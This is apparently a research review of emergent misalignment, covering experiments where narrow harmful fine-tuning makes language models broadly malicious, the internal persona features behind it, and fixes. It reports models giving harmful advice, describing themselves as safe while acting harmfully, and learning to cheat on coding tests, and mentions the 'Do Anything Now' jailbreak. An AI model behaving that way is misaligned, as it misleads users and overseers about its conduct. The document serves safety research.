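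They could also produce it with a tiny change to a model. Many researchers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction. In its simplest form, called rank 1, the correction to a table of weights W comes from two vectors, u and v:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

A rank-1 adapter adds a correction, uvᵀ, to a layer's weight matrix W. For an input x, this adds (v·x)u to the layer's output, so the output shifts along u in proportion to how much of x lies along v. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while u and v together contain 10,000. Domingues and colleagues note that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. An adapter that small could hardly store opinions about Nazis, advice about poison and plans for ruling the world, so fine-tuning must mostly be making the model use something it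 had already learned.

Replications with insecure code have been much less consistent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained two versions of each of 12 open models, one on secure code and one on insecure code. It measured the difference between the two versions to exclude any damage caused by fine-tuning on any code. When given an unfinished sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote that the speaker would track the person down with a gun.

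Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned in both training runs. Each has more than 200 billion weights. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, so size accounted for about 45% of the variation.

When the same project fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of medical data, because the test included questions about harm and human safety, which are close to what the models had learned to get wrong. The role of model size is also unsettled. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and misalignment among eight open models, although the largest had only 70 billion weights.

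### Why training settles on general malice

A model could in principle learn to write bad code and remain helpful about everything else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that this narrow solution exists, but that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it. To get it, they added a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

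KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)]

Suppose the original model gives a safe answer to some everyday question with probability 0.99 and a harmful one with probability 0.01. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence of the fine-tuned model's probabilities from the original's is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01), or about 1.18. If nothing changes, it is 0. When training penalises this divergence on questions outside the harmful subject, the model can reduce its loss, the error that training tries to minimise, only by learning the bad advice while keeping its answers on other subjects close to the original's.

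Soligo and colleagues then compared the general and narrow solutions in three ways:

- **Loss:** the general solution reached a lower loss, so it was the more efficient way to reproduce the bad examples.
- **Stability:** they disturbed each solution slightly, and the general one held up better.
- **Influence:** the general solution had more effect on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pre-training.

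The general solution's lower loss and greater stability help explain why training reaches it, since training tends towards solutions with lower loss and stays with those that small disturbances don't undo. The direction behind the general solution also affects predictions across ordinary text, so it probably represents a distinction the model already uses, such as whether a speaker means harm. The narrow solution needs that distinction and also a rule about when to apply it.

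Evans makes a similar argument about characters. Pre-training text contains plenty of people who are bad in many ways, but hardly anyone who sabotages Python code and is otherwise kind and honest. A generally malicious assistant is therefore the more probable author of the fine-tuning examples. This fits with Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects a persona. But behaving well before fine-tuning may not protect a model much. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which models pre-trained on four different data mixtures all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that was least misaligned beforehand.

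In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without using a special penalty. They tried 29 schedules for changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. None gave better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. They acknowledge that the schedules may all have led to much the same solution, in which case the search tested few distinct solutions.

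Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern behind such failures. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often unsafe answers appeared there (p_in) and in another subject (p_out). With many different training settings, the two rates followed roughly the same line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

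The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, for instance, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 84% of the time has a predicted position of 0.1 for home repairs, or unsafe answers 54% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical answers 50% of the time, the prediction for home repairs would be 31%.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along its line. Unsafe behaviour spread less only because the model had learned less of it. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter than training only the first three, with the slope β for medical advice and home repairs falling from 0.63 to 0.37. Fine-tuning can therefore stay fairly narrow without a KL penalty, but this requires controlling which layers change.

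The results for flattery were different. Models that learned to flatter users on legal questions did so about as often on other subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained. Mukherjee and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion weights, but if this holds for larger models, a company that rewards flattery in one part of its training data should expect it on other subjects too. Their predictions for a model left out of the fit were much more accurate for flattery than for unsafe advice.

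In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models that became misaligned had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-code task before the wider misalignment appeared. They seem to have first reached something like the narrow solution, then lost it with further training. This order complicates the idea that general malice is simply easier to learn. It fits the finding about stability better than the idea that a model immediately adopts a malicious character to explain the data. With medical advice, however, the wider misalignment appeared much earlier.

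### How general the malice is

Even broadly malicious models tend to answer more harmfully when a prompt resembles their training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 real user prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each prompt were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

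Misalignment depended on format as well as subject. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content either as advice or as code, and found that the code format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. This may explain part of the gap between insecure code and bad medical advice, since the usual test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks.

For comparison, the researchers told the original models to act evil. On average, harm from these prompted models had almost no relationship with distance from the training data. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. Their results count against a complete switch, but they are compatible with Evans's mixture, in which a malicious persona takes over more often when a question resembles the training examples. Li and colleagues also dispute Soligo and colleagues' finding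 that models fine-tuned on different data converge on one internal direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles.

### Harmless facts that point to Hitler

Fine-tuning can make a model malicious even when no single training example is harmful. In a later study, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues collected 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite music. Each fact was innocent and would fit many other people, so checking the examples one at a time would not have revealed a problem. A model trained on all 90 facts identified itself as Hitler and expressed extreme views on unrelated questions.

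The result is good evidence that a model can combine clues about a speaker and then add traits that weren't in the clues. Insecure code could work the same way if each example is weak evidence that the assistant means harm. One dataset that causes emergent misalignment contains only unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Its effect is harder to explain, because these preferences don't point to any particular villain.

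A model can make the same inference without any change in its weights. Berczi and colleagues found that biographical facts in a prompt can lead a model to adopt a figure's identity and harmful views. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) built on this work by putting up to 32 such facts in the prompt of Google's Gemma 3 27B for 44 historical and fictional figures.

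But these characters are less complete than their best-known answers suggest. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts. When asked who it was, the model often called itself the chancellor of Germany, but it was equally likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" It had learned to bring up Hitler when asked about identity, without reliably keeping track of who was supposed to be Hitler.

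The insecure-code version of GPT-4.1 was even less consistent. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. They put 175 clear questions to each model 20 times and had a judge sort the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. They then calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If 20 answers split evenly between two positions, H is 0.69, and raising e to that power gives 2, the effective number of positions. Ordinary chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average H of 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. The insecure-code model averaged 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 78%, so some of the inconsistency may come from general damage to the model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the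 Hitler model gave contradictory answers too, and its mathematics score didn't fall.

Saying that these models have "a malicious persona" oversimplifies their behavior if a persona means consistent values and claims about oneself. They often produce malicious characters, but they switch between them and sometimes return to the Assistant. The word "persona" fits models trained on bad advice somewhat better because their individual answers are more coherent, though Graham and colleagues did not test whether those models contradict themselves.

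### Is the experiment too artificial?

The original experiment fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and nothing else, which is not how companies finish training chatbots. Evans himself calls this setup "somewhat artificial". *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that narrow data doesn't realistically represent full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. Graham and colleagues tried this with models trained on politically slanted economics answers, and the models became as consistent as the original, but they did not try it with insecure code.

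Some results also depend on accidental details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a misaligned model seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but much of this recovery came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the model. When Li and colleagues added random text to the end of the standard questions without changing their meaning, one insecure-code model's average harm score for a given question varied by about 70 points on a 100-point scale.

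These objections weaken claims about exact rates and lasting changes of character, but not the central result, because the secure-code control differed only in lacking the vulnerabilities. Anyone who can fine-tune a released model could cause the same effect, either deliberately or by using data they haven't checked. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that nothing prevents people with such access from undoing much of a model's alignment.

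Developers can also cause the effect by accident. Anthropic found it in a more realistic experiment, where a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Evans gives another example from Anthropic, which had built "helpful-only" models that answer even dangerous requests so that staff can measure the models' capabilities. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that these models had some unintended malicious tendencies. Anthropic didn't release them to the public, but its staff used them to develop other models.

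The insecure-code experiments make one part of the suggested explanation for the shifts in Bing, Grok and GPT-4o more plausible, because the models in them also generalized from limited evidence about a speaker to opinions that the evidence didn't contain. They don't establish that narrow training caused those shifts. Grok praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions, and the experiments can't show what was in Grok's training data.

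### Results on 2026 models

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on the most advanced commercial chatbots. In June 2026, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* described GPT-4.1, by then more than a year old, as the largest advanced model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service. Tests of newer models therefore mostly use open ones.

The broadest comparison so far is the one that Domingues and colleagues published in November 2026. They measured how far fine-tuning moved each model from its original rate of harmful behaviour, r, towards the worst possible rate:

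shift = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

If a model deceived users in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4/0.8, or 50%. The table gives averages over eight behaviours and thirteen training datasets for six of the eight models.

| Model | Average shift | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 56.5% | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.6% | −11.1 points |
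| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | −26.5 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.0% | −14.2 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.9% | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.1% | −0.1 points |

The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least. Gemma 4's deception score moved 42.5% of the way to the worst possible rate, but most of its other scores hardly changed. Deception was already common in all the models before fine-tuning, so a shift of this size adds fewer bad answers than it would for a rarer behaviour.

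The result for Qwen3.8 may reflect the fine-tuning method more than the model's safety. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention. The other 48 use a different mechanism to combine information from earlier tokens, and the researchers' LoRA adapters did not change that mechanism. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training may have had too little effect on this model.

Results from related models support that caution. Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe advice spread from one subject to others in Falcon Mamba 7B, which also uses a mechanism other than attention. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the earlier Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, and the model gave harmful answers. Researchers could test whether Qwen3.8 is more resistant by fine-tuning all of its weights on the same thirteen datasets and checking that it had learned the bad behaviour in each one before measuring how far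 that behaviour spread.

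## Looking for the malicious persona inside fine-tuned models

The insecure-code experiments suggest that fine-tuning brings out a character the model had already learned, but most of the evidence came from the models' outputs. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that character inside GPT-4o. They found a few features that became more active after training on bad advice, and adding just one of them to the original model's activations made it write like a villain. Researchers have since found similar features in open models and tested whether they exist before harmful fine-tuning.

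### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues first made a wider range of misaligned models. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

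The researchers used their SAE to find what fine-tuning had changed. They had trained the SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, because they expected the features that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. They selected the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose average activity had risen most across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature, adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these ten from the misaligned models reduced misalignment.

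The increase in activity alone would have been a poor predictor of a feature's effect. The feature with the strongest effect ranked only tenth by that measure, and another of the final ten ranked 573rd.

The search could also miss features that fine-tuning created. An SAE trained on the base model can show that an old feature has become more active, but it describes every later version of GPT-4o using directions learned before the fine-tuning.

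### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues named the strongest feature "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include a transcript of German airmen laughing about firing on a crowd, and Harry Potter fan fiction in which a character plots to force Harry into marriage. In ChatGPT conversations, the feature is most active on jailbreaks in which the user tells the model to play an abnormal character, such as "Do Anything Now".

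Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code, but reduced it less in those fine-tuned on bad legal advice. The feature therefore contributes to the misalignment, though it may not be the only cause in every model.

The change in this feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the well-behaved ones. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still 0. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

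More evidence, which doesn't depend on interpreting an SAE, comes from the reasoning that the model o3-mini writes out before it answers. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for giving wrong answers. Before this training, the model often referred in its reasoning to its role as ChatGPT. Afterward, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT" instead. The training only scored its answers and gave it no malicious text to imitate, so it probably drew these characters from what it already knew.

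The ten features don't all represent a single malicious persona, however. Several relate to sarcasm, including one that is active throughout long passages of terrible advice given as a joke. Adding the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas adding a satire feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong answers had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and wrote more absurd replies. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the effect of any one feature.

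### The feature that marks the Assistant

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, applies the same search to the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. This time, the researchers added each feature to misaligned models to see whether it would restore good behaviour.

The most effective protective feature, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, was also the one whose activation had fallen furthest. Adding it back brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent, whereas adding any of the other protective features made the models less coherent. On web pages, the feature is most active in instructions and explanations. In conversations, it peaks at the end of the marker that opens each of the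 chatbot's turns, where it is more active than any other feature in the SAE.

Adding the toxic persona feature through steering caused misalignment, and subtracting it reduced misalignment. Many protective features reduced misalignment when added to a misaligned model, but subtracting them from the original GPT-4o caused little misalignment. Subtracting the assistant persona feature made the answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

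A likely reason is that weakening the Assistant doesn't determine which character replaces it. Lu and colleagues found, for example, that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far along the Assistant Axis. The toxic persona feature makes a particular kind of character more likely, so it can cause harm by itself. Training on bad advice seems to both weaken the Assistant and make a harmful character more likely, and restoring the Assistant is then enough to outweigh that character.

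This result doesn't mean that losing the assistant persona feature caused the misalignment. The researchers added the feature at 0.4 times the typical size of the activations, and a push that strong towards the Assistant could overcome many different faults. OpenAI suggests that training a model to adopt any new persona may suppress the default one, but it has not yet tested this with harmless personas.

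### Removing a subspace before training can use it

Both OpenAI searches started by comparing GPT-4o with versions that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a July 2026 paper by the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, instead starts with an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was the same, the difference in activations reflected what the model had read about the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference, which together define a subspace. The subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces would score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

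Next, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the shared subspace from its activations. For a single direction u of length 1, the rule is:

h ← h − u(u·h)

With u = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and h = (1, 7, 3), the projection u·h is 3. Subtracting 3u from h gives (−0.8, 7, 0.6), whose projection is 0. The model can then use only the part of h at right angles to u. Nadaf also added the subspace to the untouched model and, in a separate experiment, removed it from the weight gradient, the corrections that training makes to the weights.

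| Use of the subspace | Misalignment rate | Rate in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Added to the untouched model, at the highest dose within the set range | 45.4% | 0% with a random vector added |
| Removed from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing removed |

Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data gave a rate of 27.7%. Adding the subspace to a model that had not been fine-tuned gave a higher rate, while at least 98% of the model's answers remained coherent. This is strong evidence that the directions can produce broad misalignment and that they exist before fine-tuning.

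The third result seems odd, because training changes activations by changing weights. A likely explanation is that the original weights can already produce activity along these directions. Blocking weight changes in those directions still lets training alter the inputs to the original weights, which can then produce more of that activity. The two removal experiments also trained different weights, so their results aren't exactly comparable.

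Removing the subspace also cut the model's score for giving bad advice on the training subject from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had hoped the model would still learn to do this. This score and the misalignment rate aren't independent, because both come from the same judge's alignment ratings. Even so, the experiment can't show whether removing the subspace stopped the bad behaviour from spreading or stopped the model from learning it at all.

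The timing of the removal also mattered. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was writing its answers, misalignment fell by 36%. Once the model has learned the behaviour, it may have other ways to express it, or removal at that stage may be less effective.

Nadaf took the subspace from a post-trained model, so it might have formed during post-training. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt give some evidence that pre-training is enough. They took a persona direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The direction had kept some of its meaning, but the effect was small.

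### Villains in web text

If these features come from pre-training, researchers should be able to identify some of the text behind them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for that text (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, August 2026). They repeated the search for persona features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights, which they had fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal or security advice.

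Of 126 features that looked relevant, 25 caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest, from Gemma 3 27B, is active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Adding it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The researchers also steered with 50 features per model, chosen at random from those that had changed most, and these almost never caused coherent misalignment.

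OpenAI's finding that some features protect against misalignment was also replicated. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a feature for claims about the assistant's role reduced misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. However, a feature's ability to cause misalignment didn't predict how well subtracting it would fix a misaligned model.

To trace the features to text, Vetter and colleagues measured their activity on a million web pages and read the 1,000 pages that activated each one most. For some features, these pages contained fictional villains, stories of domination or first-person accounts of abuse. For sarcasm features, the pages covered many subjects and had only a mocking tone in common. The companies haven't published the models' training data, so the researchers used an open collection of similar web text. The pages indicate what kind of writing a feature represents, but they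 don't prove that the model learned it from that writing.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on the pages. They used another model to write a suitable user prompt for each page and to remove web clutter without changing the content or tone. The fine-tuning failed to produce coherent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.58%, in Gemma 3, and by then 32% of the model's answers were incoherent.

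Training produced more misalignment when GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer inspired by each page. Gemma 3's misalignment rate rose to 10.42%, with just under 10% of its answers incoherent. Similar pairs based on randomly chosen pages produced a rate of only 3.96% at the same training setting. The villainous content therefore mattered, but only in a form that changed how the model answered as an assistant.

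Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that the synthetic pairs do this efficiently. On this view, a villainous reply to a user teaches the model that the assistant is a villain, while a story only teaches it about villains. But the human-written pages also appeared as replies to prompts, so the reply format alone isn't enough to attach the persona. The way models phrase answers may matter, or the pages may have been so unlike normal replies that training on them mostly damaged the model. Researchers could test this by training a model on direct, harmful answers that people wrote to the same questions.

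### The persona selection model

These results fit the persona selection model, the idea that post-training selects and refines one of the characters a model learned in pre-training. That character's traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Marks and colleagues named the idea, but it is older than their work. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds that developers assemble this character from fragments of many speakers, so it may carry over values that nobody chose.

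On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. In its strictest form, fine-tuning resembles Bayes' rule for updating probabilities:

P(character | example) ∝ P(example | character) × P(character)

Suppose a model gives a malicious assistant a probability of 1% and a helpful one 99%. A malicious assistant would slip a vulnerability into someone's code half the time, and a helpful one would do so by mistake 5% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5/0.05 = 10. Two examples raise the odds from 1:99 to 100:99, a probability of about 50%. If the user asks for flawed code for a security class, both characters would write it, so the odds hardly change.

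The example explains why the security-class version of the insecure-code data caused much less misalignment. Real fine-tuning is messier, though, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict form somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also warn that features from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find mostly old features even if new ones mattered just as much.

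Other experiments support a link between the Assistant and the characters in a model's training text. Tice and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, added more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training data and got a worse-behaved assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on traits from characters it resembled. Since those stories contain no direct evidence about the Assistant, the result suggests that the model represents it partly as one more character, and that changing similar characters can change it too.

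If implied intent matters, as the account holds, insecure code should cause more harm than the same code written for a class. Nadaf tested this by measuring how the first training step changed the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code raised it more, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared, and ordinary friendly chat pushed more strongly towards misaligned answers than either dataset. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and models trained on the classroom version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time, the reverse of what the account predicts.

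The rates are low and come from a single model with 14 billion weights, so they don't disprove the much larger difference in GPT-4o. But they suggest that a smaller model may not draw the same conclusion about intent. Evans had offered a similar explanation for why weaker models showed less misalignment.

### Losing the ability to keep characters apart

Davi Bastos Costa and Renato Vicente propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training also damages the mechanism a model uses to play characters. That damage might explain why Graham and colleagues' insecure-code model gave incompatible descriptions of itself.

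To test their idea, Costa and Vicente had models play 100 different people and answer a 30-question morality survey on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent in all four models tested. By the researchers' measure, consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code.

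Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind. The extra damage from insecure code doesn't look like a general loss of ability, because the models kept their scores on a knowledge test. GPT-4o also answered all 300 questions correctly on a simple task that used the same answer format.

The researchers then looked inside Qwen3-235B as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions the model effectively used to tell them apart:

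PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. If four directions each have a variation of 4, PR is 16²/64 = 4. If the variations are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total is the same but PR is about 1.5. The model trained on insecure code had a lower PR than both the original model and the one trained on secure code, most clearly in the last layers.

"Collapse" may be too strong a word. After the insecure-code training, the average answers of different characters were 70% further apart across the four models. The characters had become cruder and less stable, but they hadn't merged into one. Costa and Vicente present this as an addition to persona selection, since a model could both favour a darker character and play every character worse.

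### Neighbouring features and shared weights

Emergent misalignment might also come from overlap between features, with no judgement about character involved. A model represents far more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions of many features must overlap. The SAE for Gemma 3 27B, for example, has 49 features for every dimension. Vetter and colleagues describe a proposal by Minegishi and colleagues that training data causes emergent misalignment when its features lie close to toxic ones.

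Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and a toxic feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If training adds 2 to the activations along the first direction, their projection onto the toxic direction rises by 1.2, even if the training data contains nothing toxic. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Minegishi and colleagues found that the closeness of the two directions predicts whether misalignment emerges.

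This account and persona selection can both be true. Features for sabotage and cruelty may lie close together because the same characters do both in pre-training text. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could use training data that lies close to toxic features but doesn't suggest a bad speaker. They could start with the unpopular aesthetic preferences that also cause emergent misalignment.

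Features are patterns in activations, but the cause may also be traceable to particular weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight contributed to bad answers. They multiplied each weight by its gradient, which measures how the error on those answers changes as the weight changes. If a weight is 0.2 and its gradient is −0.5, setting it to zero raises the error by about 0.1, so the weight was helping to produce the bad answers. They then set the most important of these weights to zero, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks.

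When Orgad and colleagues did this before fine-tuning a model on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, the model still learned the bad advice, but much less misalignment spread to other subjects. In most cases, weights chosen using one subject also reduced the spread from another. Nadaf's attempt to block changes to weights did not separate learning the bad advice from the spread of misalignment, possibly because it translated directions in the activations into weights, whereas Orgad and colleagues chose weights by their estimated effect on the bad answers.

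Orgad and colleagues also found a sparse set of weights that models need to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for malware. Removing those weights only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, so a single mechanism for all harmful output is unlikely. The first insecure-code model's refusals were earlier signs of this. A shared set of weights behind emergent misalignment is compatible with persona selection, because nobody has shown what those weights compute, and they could help the model play a malicious character.

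### Results that depend on the training method

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code once with LoRA, which adds a small correction to the weights, and once with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The LoRA model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. Full fine-tuning also moved the activations slightly away from the persona direction.

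One possible explanation is that a small correction to a model's weights has too little capacity to learn the hidden flaws separately, so it uses a persona the model already has, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow task. That can't be a general rule, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes all of GPT-4o's weights, and training on insecure code still made GPT-4o misaligned. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice also produced misaligned answers over 20% of the time.

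Their strangest result was that steering a model away from the malicious persona during training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%. Steering in random directions didn't raise it, and the result held in three training runs.

Drake and Eberstadt explain this as the model learning to compensate for the steering. Suppose steering subtracts 2 from the projection onto the persona direction, but the training data favours a value of 1. The model learns to add 3. When the steering stops, the full 3 remains, and the persona is stronger than it would have been without steering. Nadaf's method avoids this problem because it resets the projection to zero however much the model adds. Drake and Eberstadt also tried that kind of removal in models of two other sizes, and misalignment fell in both.

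### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether models fine-tuned on harmful data describe themselves as harmful, as a consistent malicious character might, and found that it depends on the data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of a safe AI or a harmful one was more like itself. The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the harmful description 96–100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the safe one.

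The second group was no safer. The researchers asked 350 questions ten times each and kept the most harmful answer to each question. The security-advice model gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the questions, more than any model that had called itself harmful. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it was right 97% of the time if that answer was harmless but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

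The persona selection model can explain why a harmful model describes itself as good, because plenty of villains do the same. But if it can also explain a model that describes itself as harmful, neither self-description tests it well. A better test would be to check whether features linked to deception are active while the model describes itself. Active features would suggest a lying character. If they were inactive, training may have changed the model's behavior without changing the Assistant's usual self-description.

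Weckauff and colleagues have preliminary evidence for the second possibility. In every model, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were almost at right angles, so one could change without the other. But the denials were only partial. When asked to rate themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the models that chose the safe description scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

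### What the persona account leaves unexplained

The evidence supports a limited version of the persona selection model. Harmful fine-tuning strengthens directions that models already use to represent certain kinds of speakers, and in several models researchers can increase or reduce misalignment by changing those directions. The evidence for one complete malicious character is much weaker, because the directions differ between datasets, the fine-tuned models play characters less consistently, and their descriptions of themselves may not match their behavior.

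Nobody has traced the whole path from flawed code to the toxic persona feature. Researchers can measure the feature before and after training, but they don't know which computations make the model treat a missing security check as a sign of bad character. Wang and colleagues suggest studying circuits, the chains of computation that connect features to one another and to the output. They also note that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

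The role of pre-training text is also unproven. A direct test would be to train two models from scratch, one without stories about villains, and fine-tune both on the same bad advice. Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford this. If the model trained without those stories became just as malicious, it might have built a villain persona from other text, or the features might represent something more general than a character.

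The Assistant's character may not account for all of a chatbot's behaviour either. Marks and colleagues describe a model that is trained to keep users engaged and learns to switch to whichever persona suits each user. The model would pursue engagement even if none of its personas had that goal. A search for persona features could find every persona such a model used and still miss the rule for choosing between them.

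## Fixes for bad fine-tuning, and the misbehaviour they left behind

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model became broadly misaligned after it learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training. Ordinary safety training then fixed its chat answers but left much of the misbehaviour in other kinds of work. In later experiments, some misbehaviour similarly remained after several other fixes for emergent misalignment.

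### A model that learned to cheat on its tests

When developers use reinforcement learning to teach coding, a program runs the model's solution against a set of tests and gives a reward if they pass. In reward hacking, the model gets the reward by cheating the tests instead of doing the task. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe three cheats from Anthropic's study, which they reproduced at the UK AI Security Institute:

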